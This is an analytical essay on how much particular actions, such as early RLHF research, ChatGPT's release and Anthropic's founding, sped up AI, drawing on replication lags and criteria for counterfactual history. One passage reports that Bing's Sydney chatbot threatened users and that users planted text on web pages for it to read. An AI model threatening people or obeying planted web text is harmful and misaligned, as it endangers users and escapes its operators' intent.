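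Deaths give a cleaner comparison because their timing usually has little to do with the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar areas whose leading figure had lived. Collaborators published less in the affected areas, but other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited.

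So a field can replace a star scientist's output and still change direction. Outsiders apparently stayed away while the star was alive. For AI, this suggests that removing a leading laboratory could make room for others with different priorities. But the studies count papers and do not show when particular results arrived. They also concern American-style biomedicine, where plenty of trained outsiders were ready to move in, whereas few people outside OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems on expensive human ratings in 2017.

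### Was early work on RLHF replaceable?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The main alternative, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. OpenAI used RLHF in making ChatGPT. Safety researchers had done much to develop the technique, so some of their colleagues concluded that safety work had helped set off the race.

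Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT's release. He recounts that he first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using artificial feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to go straight to human feedback. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then joined and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano ran the team until the start of 2021. He wanted to get the simple method working because he thought harder alignment problems would be difficult to study without it.

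Christiano's defence combines all three quantities. He thinks someone else would certainly have developed RLHF, since it grew more obvious as models became more useful. He expects the delay would have been short, because companies would have turned to RLHF once it mattered commercially. And he thinks the substitutes were nearly as good, since imitation worked almost as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious faults. In the comments he pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, trained by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, and said he had seen comparisons showing real but modest gains. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was built for conversation, was easy to access, and revealed progress the public had missed.

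Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed on every count. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also argued that, for a long time, no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Habryka put that time at a year and a half, but GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

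He overstated one point. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. But Irving worked on Sparrow, and DeepMind researchers had co-authored the original 2017 paper on human preferences, so DeepMind does not count as an independent replacement either. Older and more independent work had used similar ideas. By 2009 Knox and Stone had trained software agents on reward signals from human trainers. Someone would therefore likely have reached RLHF eventually, but this is little evidence of when anyone would have paid to apply it to large language models.

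Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano thought he would have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. Habryka replied that Schulman shared the concern about safety and might have dropped the project if somebody had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. He asked for examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's circle. Those are the right examples to ask for, because people from the same team tell us little about what would have happened without it.

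Yet the absence of a team that developed RLHF independently is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI published its methods from 2017 onwards, so rivals could have copied RLHF instead of inventing it, and mostly didn't. Their inaction before ChatGPT shows that they did not value the technique much. It doesn't show how quickly they would have developed it once a popular chatbot made its value clear. Christiano's argument that commercial demand would have produced RLHF has its own weakness, because RLHF may have helped create that demand. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI company Conjecture makes the related objection that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and that few researchers were working at the leading edge before ChatGPT.

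Another of Habryka's complaints relied on his memory of earlier arguments, and he allowed that he might be misremembering. He recalled defenders of RLHF research saying that the work might well not happen without them, and Christiano doubting that it would matter much commercially, since otherwise people focused on capabilities would already be doing it. If he is right, the defenders treated the work as hard to replace when they counted its benefits but easy to replace when they counted its harms.

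Replaceability has to apply to both the benefits and the harms. If RLHF was coming a year later regardless, then doing it early gave safety researchers an extra year to work with it and companies an extra year to use it. A commenter made a stronger argument to Christiano, that if others would have done RLHF anyway, his own work must have been neutral. He answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most of science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner. He also said that much of the follow-up research RLHF was supposed to make possible did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it needed. He conceded that researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suited small models.

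That concession weakens the case for the early work more than anything about Schulman does, because it shrinks the main benefit of starting early without reducing the speedup. Christiano thought the best argument against safety researchers' involvement was that they helped train language models at all, work that might have been harder to replace than RLHF.

### What Sydney showed about the next best method

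In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. Users soon found that it called itself Sydney, and that in long conversations it could become hostile, threaten people or declare its love for them. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned it on examples of conversations and had skipped RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Sydney was an example of what a company could do with the next best method, and it was not commercially viable, so RLHF mattered a great deal.

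Christiano thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly and that supervised fine-tuning could have produced a much better model. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, and neither of those had RLHF. If he is right, Sydney is poor evidence of what a competent firm would have achieved with supervised fine-tuning. Habryka granted that data quality could be the explanation, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its faults would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

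Gwern and others made a better point in Habryka's favour. Christiano compared the two OpenAI models on ordinary tasks, and average answer quality may be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Sydney's users planted text on web pages for it to find. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers, so RLHF could add little to average quality and still determine whether the product was fit to release.

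On 14 March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 since its launch. Sydney and ChatGPT had different underlying models, and Sydney could also search the web, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Microsoft did not explain in the announcement how it had fine-tuned the model, so Gwern's account of the missing RLHF is still a guess.

Microsoft's first remedy, within two weeks of the launch, was to limit users to five exchanges per conversation, because long conversations tended to confuse the system. Christiano said companies would find crude fixes of this kind. The limit worked well enough to keep the product online, but made it much less useful. Sydney therefore supports the middle position that, without RLHF, companies would probably have released more limited and less reliable chatbots until somebody improved the training.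 It gives no good way to tell whether that improvement would have taken three months or two years.

### When each entrant draws in others

The calculations so far assume that rivals' plans did not depend on who went first. Critics of safety-minded laboratories disagree, arguing that a new laboratory shows investors that competition is possible, bids for staff and pushes the leader to release sooner. In a 2023 debate about Anthropic, one critic argued that almost nobody else was close to OpenAI at the time, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stuck with its existing products for longer. Habryka had a similar worry about ChatGPT. Besides any weeks it took off the time to AGI, he feared that it had brought Google and Microsoft into the race, and that their commitment would make regulation harder.

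Glover had described the mechanism in 1975 and called it a *spiral*. Sometimes the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence falls and more people sell. An act that seems to make no difference can therefore help start or add to a process that has large effects.

Spirals also distort the evidence for replaceability. A rival that releases an equivalent product six months after the first laboratory may have started only because it saw that laboratory succeed, so the six-month gap may understate the speedup. If the rival is equally likely to have been independent and six months behind, or a follower that would otherwise have released its product three years after the first laboratory, the expected speedup is 21 months. Counting rivals after the event therefore tends to make the pioneer look more replaceable than it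 was.

The reply in the Anthropic debate was that the effect is probably real but small when there are many players, since each feels pressure whatever any one of them does. This is convincing for the tenth laboratory but much less so for the second. It therefore matters how many serious competitors there were when the decision was made, and that number was different in 2015, 2021 and 2023.

Christiano also made a broader objection, that Habryka's reasoning gave each event too much influence. OpenAI's existence, Google's early reluctance to scale up its models, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3 all plausibly drew others in. If each gets credit for a large share of the investment that followed, the shares add up to far more than the total. He later conceded that the effects need not add up this way. If yearly investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent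 influences could each move it by $10 billion, because the squares of the effects add up rather than the effects themselves. His warning is still a useful check on any one estimate, since anyone who says that a single laboratory drew in the whole industry should be able to explain how much the other causes contributed.

Glover admitted that it is often impossible to say where a spiral begins or how quickly it will grow. A critic who relies on one therefore needs evidence that particular rivals changed their plans in response, such as by raising a budget or bringing forward a release. Without such evidence, the critic has reason to doubt a short estimate of the delay but cannot justify a longer one.

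## How many months an action sped up AI

Several people have estimated how much sooner AI will arrive because of a particular decision. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT brought transformative AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks. A critic of Anthropic estimated that the company's existence sped up AI by three to five months. Each estimate depends on a series of guesses, and most disputes about an estimate are about one of those guesses.

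### From an earlier release to earlier transformative AI

The chain usually runs as follows:

1. Somebody acts, for instance by founding a laboratory or releasing a chatbot.
2. A product or a paper appears earlier than it otherwise would have.
3. It draws in money and talented people who would have come later or gone elsewhere.
4. The leading developers make faster progress.
5. Transformative AI arrives earlier.

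The second step is expressed in months, the third in dollars and people, the fourth in a rate of progress, and the fifth in months again. Nobody has measured the rates for converting each unit into the next.

Suppose a company holds back a finished chatbot for three months, but its engineers keep training the next model and well-funded rivals carry on as before. Transformative AI might be delayed by only a few days. It would be delayed by the full three months if holding back the chatbot also held up whatever limits progress most. For example, if chips are the limit and a manufacturer orders its next factory only after seeing the chatbot succeed, the factory opens three months late and everything that needs its chips is delayed too.

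An action can also affect the race between AI laboratories without speeding up AI. A paper that helps the tenth-best laboratory catch up with the fifth adds a contender, which may make the race more dangerous. But it doesn't speed up the leader unless the new contender scares the leader into moving faster or discovers something the leader can use.

### How quickly others caught up with GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) is the fullest attempt to count months in the early part of the chain. It covers nine language models, including GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Outside researchers waited 23 months for an equally good model they could download, Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022. OPT-175B was also the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3.

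These lags measure the time until a follower caught up, whereas the speedup is the time until the same thing would have happened without the pioneer. A lag underestimates the speedup if the follower learned from the pioneer, and overestimates it if the follower moved more slowly because the thing already existed.

Both of Cottier's lags have this problem. Meta built OPT-175B partly because OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-3, so without GPT-3 it would have had nothing to copy and there would be no 23-month lag to measure. Gopher was a more independent effort. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that people at DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived there in October 2019, well before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The lag also depends on which dates one compares. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published its paper a year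 later, so counting from publication to publication gives about 18 months instead of seven.

Cottier told a reader that his best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He thought both companies already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the conviction that scaling up would be worthwhile. He couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement afterwards changed their minds.

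Cottier also estimated how early GPT-3 was, compared with what experts would have expected just before it appeared. He combined three methods:

- The average trend in the computing power used to train models pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the real date. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- Leading models often use about ten times as much computing power as the trend predicts. Allowing for that gave July 2020, only two months after the real date. He gave this 50%.
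- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards scaling about a year early. He gave this 20%.

The weighted average is (0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) = 10.9, or about 11 months. Cottier's 90% interval was 5 to 17 months, which excludes the two-month estimate from the method he trusted most. Averaging shrinks the interval because it treats the methods as three noisy estimates of the same quantity. If one method is right and the others are wrong, the answer could easily be 2 months or 25 months. Cottier said the interval should probably be wider.

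His estimates for particular publications are smaller. Several of them mention GPT-NeoX-20B, a model that the volunteer collective EleutherAI built while trying to copy GPT-3.

| What developers published, or could have | Work it affected | Cottier's estimate of the speedup (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| News of GPT-3 and its results | Larger language models at Google and DeepMind | 6 months (1 to 18 months) |
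| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had released it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months (1 to 6 months) |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had released it | Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| GPT-3's training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks (0 to 6 weeks) |
| The trained models OPT-175B and BLOOM, for others to download | Performance in practical uses | Half a month (0 to 2 months) |

These estimates are all one person's judgement, although he drew on interviews and project records. They vary greatly with who benefits. The same code would have saved part-time volunteers two months and a large company's team two weeks. Cottier was also 90% confident that releasing training code after a long delay speeds up the top developers by no more than a month, since they already have their own. Learning that scaling worked helped them far more than any released file could have. Critics who blame OpenAI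 for speeding up Google therefore have a better case against its demonstration that scaling worked than against the details it disclosed.

A six-month gain at Google and DeepMind is still only an intermediate effect. It brings transformative AI forward only if one of those companies gets there first, or if its work helps or hurries whoever does. One clear case of such help is Chinchilla, a later DeepMind language model, which came with a better rule for dividing computing power between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Any developer, including OpenAI, could use this rule, and Cottier estimated that it cut the computing cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third.

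### Replication lags since 2025

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave a second test of how fast rivals follow. OpenAI announced the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* judged it a true replication. But in METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), which tested how well R1 could carry out long tasks on its own, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) only matched the leading models of seven months earlier. By these measures, DeepSeek was about four months behind in method and seven months behind in the work its model could do.

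R1 was not independent of o1 either. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) notes media reports from January that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Even if DeepSeek did not do this, o1 had already shown that the approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others see that they can too and put in more effort. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. These lags probably understate how long the followers would have taken alone.

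Some of the lag is also training time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A short lag is therefore weak evidence of how close the follower was to finding the method on its own.

More recent measurements compare models by their test scores. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months from January to May 2026. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than that of the model it is catching. Both figures may be too low, because makers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests and because leading companies don't always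 release their best models.

The choice of tests can matter more than the choice of definition. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. The eight-month figure deserves more trust because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that were not public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a longer lag for hacking skills than Epoch AI found overall. By December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put two new open-weight models 93 and 177 days behind.

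The amount of progress AI makes in a month also changes over time. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that a strong Chinese model was about six months behind, fewer than its predecessors, but added that "the months are denser now". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months and estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. On those figures, the leaders can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time were 11 months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.32 times as long. So when someone says that a laboratory moved AI forward by three months, it matters whether those are months of 2020 or of 2026.

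### ChatGPT in weeks

Christiano and Habryka worked out their estimates in early 2023, in the comments under Christiano's post on RLHF. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this was far too high. He argued that people had been underestimating language models and would soon have stopped anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He wanted to estimate how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long.

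Part of the dispute was about the word "investment". Habryka meant all spending on AI worldwide in 2023, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this and guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He settled on one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. Habryka answered that the new money would go more directly toward general intelligence than most AI spending does, and guessed that each dollar would count three to five times as much. Because of this, and a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously, he estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

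A simple model, meant only as an illustration, accounts for most of the gap between them. Assume that spending on AI doubles every year, and that transformative AI arrives when yearly spending reaches some fixed level. If a product raises spending by a fraction f, and the rise lasts, spending reaches every later level sooner by

ln(1 + f) / ln 2 years.

Doubling spending (f = 1) saves exactly one year, as it should. A rise of 2% saves about 1.5 weeks and a rise of 5% about 3.7 weeks, close to Christiano's range. Multiplying the rise by Habryka's three to five gives an effective rise of 6% to 25%, which saves about 4 to 17 weeks. The multiplier, which Habryka called a guess, can explain most of their disagreement, so they need not have held different views about how spending leads to transformative AI.

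The assumed total spending matters as much. One commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated and that the major companies would together invest closer to $50 billion. If only that spending counted, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and the model would give a speedup of about 14 weeks without a multiplier. Counting only the money aimed at general intelligence and multiplying that money's effect both make the same correction, so doing both counts it twice.

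The model's estimates also depend on the growth rate, because a given percentage of extra money saves more time when a field is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, a little over three years before. That is one doubling about every 19 months. With 19 months in place of 12, Christiano's 2% to 5% saves roughly 2.4 to 5.8 weeks, and Habryka's range becomes 7 to 27 weeks. Cloud companies' capital spending also covers things other than AI hardware, so it may understate how fast spending on AI grew.

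The most fragile assumption is that the rise in spending lasts. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same investors on its own, ChatGPT only brought their investment forward by a few months. In the model as it stands, a rise that ends before spending reaches the critical level saves no time.

### Three to five months for Anthropic

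One critic in the 2023 debate about Anthropic thought that, without Anthropic, OpenAI could have rested on its existing products. The critic guessed that, over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had caused OpenAI to add two significant features and had brought transformative AI forward by three to five months. The critic attributed most of that speedup to OpenAI releasing both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. The estimate therefore depends heavily on why OpenAI chose those release dates, and establishing that would take evidence from inside the company.

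Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagreed with the number even if the dates had moved. He called it "a big leap" to assume that releasing a product some months earlier brings transformative AI forward by the same number of months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research and scaling would have continued. The leading companies had enough money to go at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive whenever ChatGPT appeared, and image generators such as Midjourney were attracting investors too. Politicians would also have started paying attention later, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

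Karnofsky described two extreme views of how investors behave. In the first, ChatGPT created so much excitement that only calendar time limited how fast money and people could arrive, so an earlier release meant an earlier rush. In the second, investment follows the best AI that people can see, so ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered as long as GPT-4's stayed the same. He thought the truth was somewhere in between. The critic replied that ChatGPT was not an ordinary product launch, and that three months was more likely a minimum, because AI helps build better AI and because early money and talent attract more.

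That reply does not separate moving the schedule earlier from making progress faster at a given level of AI ability. Suppose that AI speeds up research once it is good enough to help. If an action makes every later step happen three months earlier, AI also becomes good enough to help three months earlier, and transformative AI arrives three months earlier, with the feedback already included. To gain more than three months, the action must make progress faster at the same level of ability, for example by permanently raising the share of income that companies spend on research. Karnofsky similarly objected that events that attract money and talent would almost certainly have happened at some point before transformative AI, so making them happen three months earlier does not obviously save more than three months.

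An early gain can also fade. The spending model gives very different results for three effects that ChatGPT might have had on AI spending from the start of 2023. The middle row assumes that progress depends on all the money spent so far, since a temporary rise would otherwise add nothing.

| Effect on spending | Weeks saved on a milestone otherwise due at the end of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
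|---|---|---|---|
| 5% higher from then on | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5% higher in 2023 only | 0.9 | 0.2 | Less than 0.1 |
| Doubles every 51 weeks instead of every 52 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In the first row, the whole schedule moves by a fixed amount. In the second, the effect fades because each new year's spending far exceeds what came before. In the third, the saving compounds, growing by a week with every doubling. All three start from small changes that nobody could have told apart in the spring of 2023, but by the end of 2028 the largest saving is about a hundred times the smallest. The evidence most likely to distinguish them is whether rivals' budgets, once raised, stayed above what they would otherwise have been, and whether they kept growing faster.

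The critic's figure is therefore right only if there was a nearly complete shift or some compounding, and the argument offered for compounding mostly supports a shift. Some fading seems likely, because the firms closest to the frontier were not short of money. That favours Karnofsky's view that the time saved was less than the change in release dates, but it doesn't show how much less, and he gave no estimate.

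The answer also depends on the action. Karnofsky was more worried about speedups from a careful AI company in mid-2022 than in 2023, when ChatGPT was already out and one more entrant could add less. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a later post, argues that founding Anthropic probably shortened the time to powerful AI significantly, while its later research shortens it "at least a little", mainly by pressing OpenAI to release products with less care. It also argues that Anthropic's presence may do more harm by making the race more hostile, which an estimate in months would not include, than by making it shorter.

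### Whether the estimates add up

Christiano's check on the $10 billion, in its corrected form, is that the squares of independent effects have to add up to the square of the total swing in investment:

(total swing)² = (first effect)² + (second effect)² + …

The effects themselves can sum to far more than the swing, because some push investment up and others push it down.

The correction makes Habryka's $10 billion figure easier to accept than he supposed. He estimated that the success or failure of products such as ChatGPT could move yearly AI investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, and concluded that ChatGPT had to account for 8% to 20% of this. Those percentages are shares of the size of the swing. As a share of the variance, $10 billion is only (10/125)² to (10/50)², or 0.6% to 4%, which leaves plenty of room for GPT-3, Google's decisions and other factors.

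The check still rules out some claims. If the typical swing is $100 billion, there is room for only four independent effects of $50 billion, so a person who credits ten separate events with $50 billion each has made a mistake somewhere. Similarly, suppose that chance events of this kind could typically move transformative AI by two years either way. That leaves room for 36 independent influences of four months each, since (24/4)² = 36. But if someone claims that each of ten actions sped up AI by four months with the other nine in place, and the effects are independent, the effects add up to 40 months because they are all in the same direction. That person must be ready to defend the claim that AI would be more than three years behind if none of the ten had happened.

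Few of the influences people argue about are independent. ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. This allows a sharper test of the critic's claim about Anthropic, because hurrying ChatGPT cannot have saved more time than releasing it did. Habryka, whose estimate for ChatGPT was the higher of the two, thought its release had saved 8 to 16 weeks, or about two to four months. Anthropic could not have saved more than that by hurrying ChatGPT, and probably saved much less, since moving a release date is a smaller change than cancelling the release. On Christiano's estimate the limit is one month. Most of the three to five months would then have to come from an earlier GPT-4, for which the critic gave no separate figure.

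## How to tell a plausible alternative history of AI from an implausible one

Every estimate of speedup is only as reliable as the alternative history it assumes. Historians and political scientists have argued about such histories for much longer than AI researchers have, and some have proposed criteria for rejecting implausible ones.

A writer might claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. His survival is the *antecedent*, the change the writer makes to the past. The absence of war is the *consequent*, the result. The writer links the two with *connecting principles*, such as the belief that Austria-Hungary would not have attacked Serbia without a pretext.

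### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published the best-known list of criteria for judging counterfactuals in 1996. Virmajoki (2020) discusses each of their six criteria in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, and the political scientist Levy (2015) revised and extended them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*.

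*Clarity* means saying exactly what changes and what follows. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. The answer depends on why there was none. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. "Without ChatGPT there would have been no race" is unclear in the same way. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back out of caution, it might have held back GPT-4 too. If it had preferred to launch GPT-4 first, the public would have met a better chatbot a few months later. The claim also doesn't specify whether there would have been no race in 2023 or no race ever. But Levy warns against adding too much detail, because each detail makes the history less likely.

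*Logical consistency*, which philosophers also call *cotenability*, requires the connecting principles to fit with one another and with the antecedent. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because somebody would have invented the motor car sooner. Jon Elster objected that people able to build cars could also have built railways. The same problem can arise with the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Anyone who argues that companies would soon have found something equally good without it, because they badly wanted better machine translation, has to explain why the same demand would not have produced the transformer. The explanation needs an obstacle that would have stopped one invention and not the other.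 Levy notes, for example, that laws or financial rules might have blocked railways but not cars.

Virmajoki thinks this criterion is too strict. If a culture of bacteria doubles every hour and has now reached 4,000, we can still say that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later, even though the culture could not have had 8,000 by now. He is right that we can remove the transformer without explaining its absence if we only want to know what it contributed. But to estimate the speedup, we also need to know how long the world would have gone without it, which depends on why it was missing.

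Under the *minimal rewrite* rule, also called *historical consistency*, an alternative history should change as few established facts as possible. In AI, a small rewrite would be to have Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 according to Fortune (2024), vote the other way. A history in which American investors never fund risky start-ups changes so much that nobody could work out what else would be different. Levy adds that a rewrite is better if the imagined event was likely beforehand and the real one unlikely. He also accepts histories in which leaders choose an option they came close to choosing, but not one they rejected because they thought its drawbacks were too great, since they would have rejected it again.

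*Theoretical consistency* requires the connecting principles to agree with well-established theory. Researchers have found that language models improve in a regular way as developers add computing power and text, so a history in which a university team with a few dozen chips matches GPT-4 in 2023 fails this test. Theories of how companies and investors behave are much weaker. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to suit itself, and the same could happen with AI. Someone who thinks progress depends on computing power will write a history in which OpenAI hardly matters, while someone who credits a few exceptional researchers will write one in which it matters a great deal. To address this, Virmajoki suggests writing out the histories that each theory allows and comparing them.

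A history has *statistical consistency* if it agrees with known regularities. A history in which nobody matches GPT-3 for ten years conflicts with the record, since DeepMind and Meta both matched it within two years. But they had GPT-3 to learn from, so the record doesn't rule out a wait of four or five years for a comparable model in a world without it. Levy thinks good statistics are too rare in this kind of work to require. He would accept other evidence, including documents that record what leaders intended to do.

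*Projectability* means that a connecting principle must make correct predictions about cases other than the one it is meant to explain. The generalisation that Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts is true, but it would fail as soon as somebody gave him a Nike one. Suppose a history rests on the principle that Google keeps finished AI products to itself until a rival forces it to release them. We could test this by looking at what Google did with its translation, speech and image systems when no rival was ahead. If it released them promptly, the writer has to explain why chatbots were different, perhaps because Google feared losing search advertising income.

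### Short predictions, streetcars and rival histories

Levy treats the statistical criterion and projectability as parts of theoretical consistency, and adds other requirements, including keeping predictions short, because each further step gives other events a chance to intervene. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, illustrates the problem with a deliberately far-fetched story in which Mozart lives to 65, founds a new artistic style that holds romanticism in check, and so prevents both world wars. Even if each of its five steps had a 50% chance, the whole story would have a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. By this standard, it is reasonable to attempt a prediction like "Google would still have had the strongest AI laboratory in 2017 without OpenAI", but not one like "AI would be safer in 2030".

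The same arithmetic makes the real past look improbable, since it also took many steps. Lebow therefore asks writers to say whether they are predicting one particular world, a group of similar worlds, or merely a world different from ours. Someone who argues that founding OpenAI backfired needs to predict only a group of worlds. The claim is that the danger would have been lower on average across the ways things might have gone without OpenAI, which a single vivid story cannot establish.

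Levy also asks writers to allow for events that would push history back to its original course, which he calls *redirecting counterfactuals*. Some historians think the United States escalated the Vietnam War because the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along soon. People can also redirect history on purpose. Lebow has argued that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making a great war unlikely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had a strong motive to fight sooner. In AI, a history in which Google gets steadily closer to building AGI alone has the same weakness, because everyone who feared that outcome would have had growing reason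 to start a competitor.

Levy expects Lebow's history and his own to be judged against each other by the same criteria, as he does for every counterfactual argument. He does not think that telling an opposing story is enough to refute Lebow.

### Are the criteria too strict, or the histories too convenient?

Lebow considers many of the proposed criteria unworkable. Some scholars want every counterfactual to follow from established laws or statistics, but he sees hardly any such laws or statistics in politics. The historian Niall Ferguson would admit only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. That would exclude accidents, such as Hitler dying in the car crash that nearly killed him in 1930. Lebow also objects to James Fearon's rule that cause and effect must lie close together, because it confines researchers to small changes with small effects.

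Lebow's own eight criteria keep clarity, cotenability and the preference for small rewrites, and put more weight on side effects. For example, had Richard Nixon won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 instead of blockading the island. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and then there might have been no communist Cuba in which to place the missiles. Lebow says his criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate good ones.

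Lebow mainly wants counterfactuals to open people's minds, and loose rules are fine for that purpose. Levy's stricter rules are better for judging whether a decision backfired, even though they leave many claims about the distant effects of AI laboratories unsupported.

Many historians reject counterfactual history. E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games", and Richard Evans wrote that "wishful thinking is everywhere" in them. Their main complaint is that writers choose the turning points and results that suit their politics. Much of the argument about AI fits this description. A laboratory's founders tend to imagine that a more reckless company would have taken its place, while critics tend to imagine that no company would have, and both reach the verdict they started with.

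The usual defense of counterfactuals is that even historians who avoid them rely on them implicitly. Lebow points out that Carr blamed Stalin for hijacking the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. Likewise, saying that OpenAI started the AI race implies that the race would otherwise have come later or not at all. Writing out the alternative history lets others check that claim. Careful work can also contradict a popular view. Levy cites Frank Harvey's study of a world in which Al Gore won the presidency in 2000. Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too.

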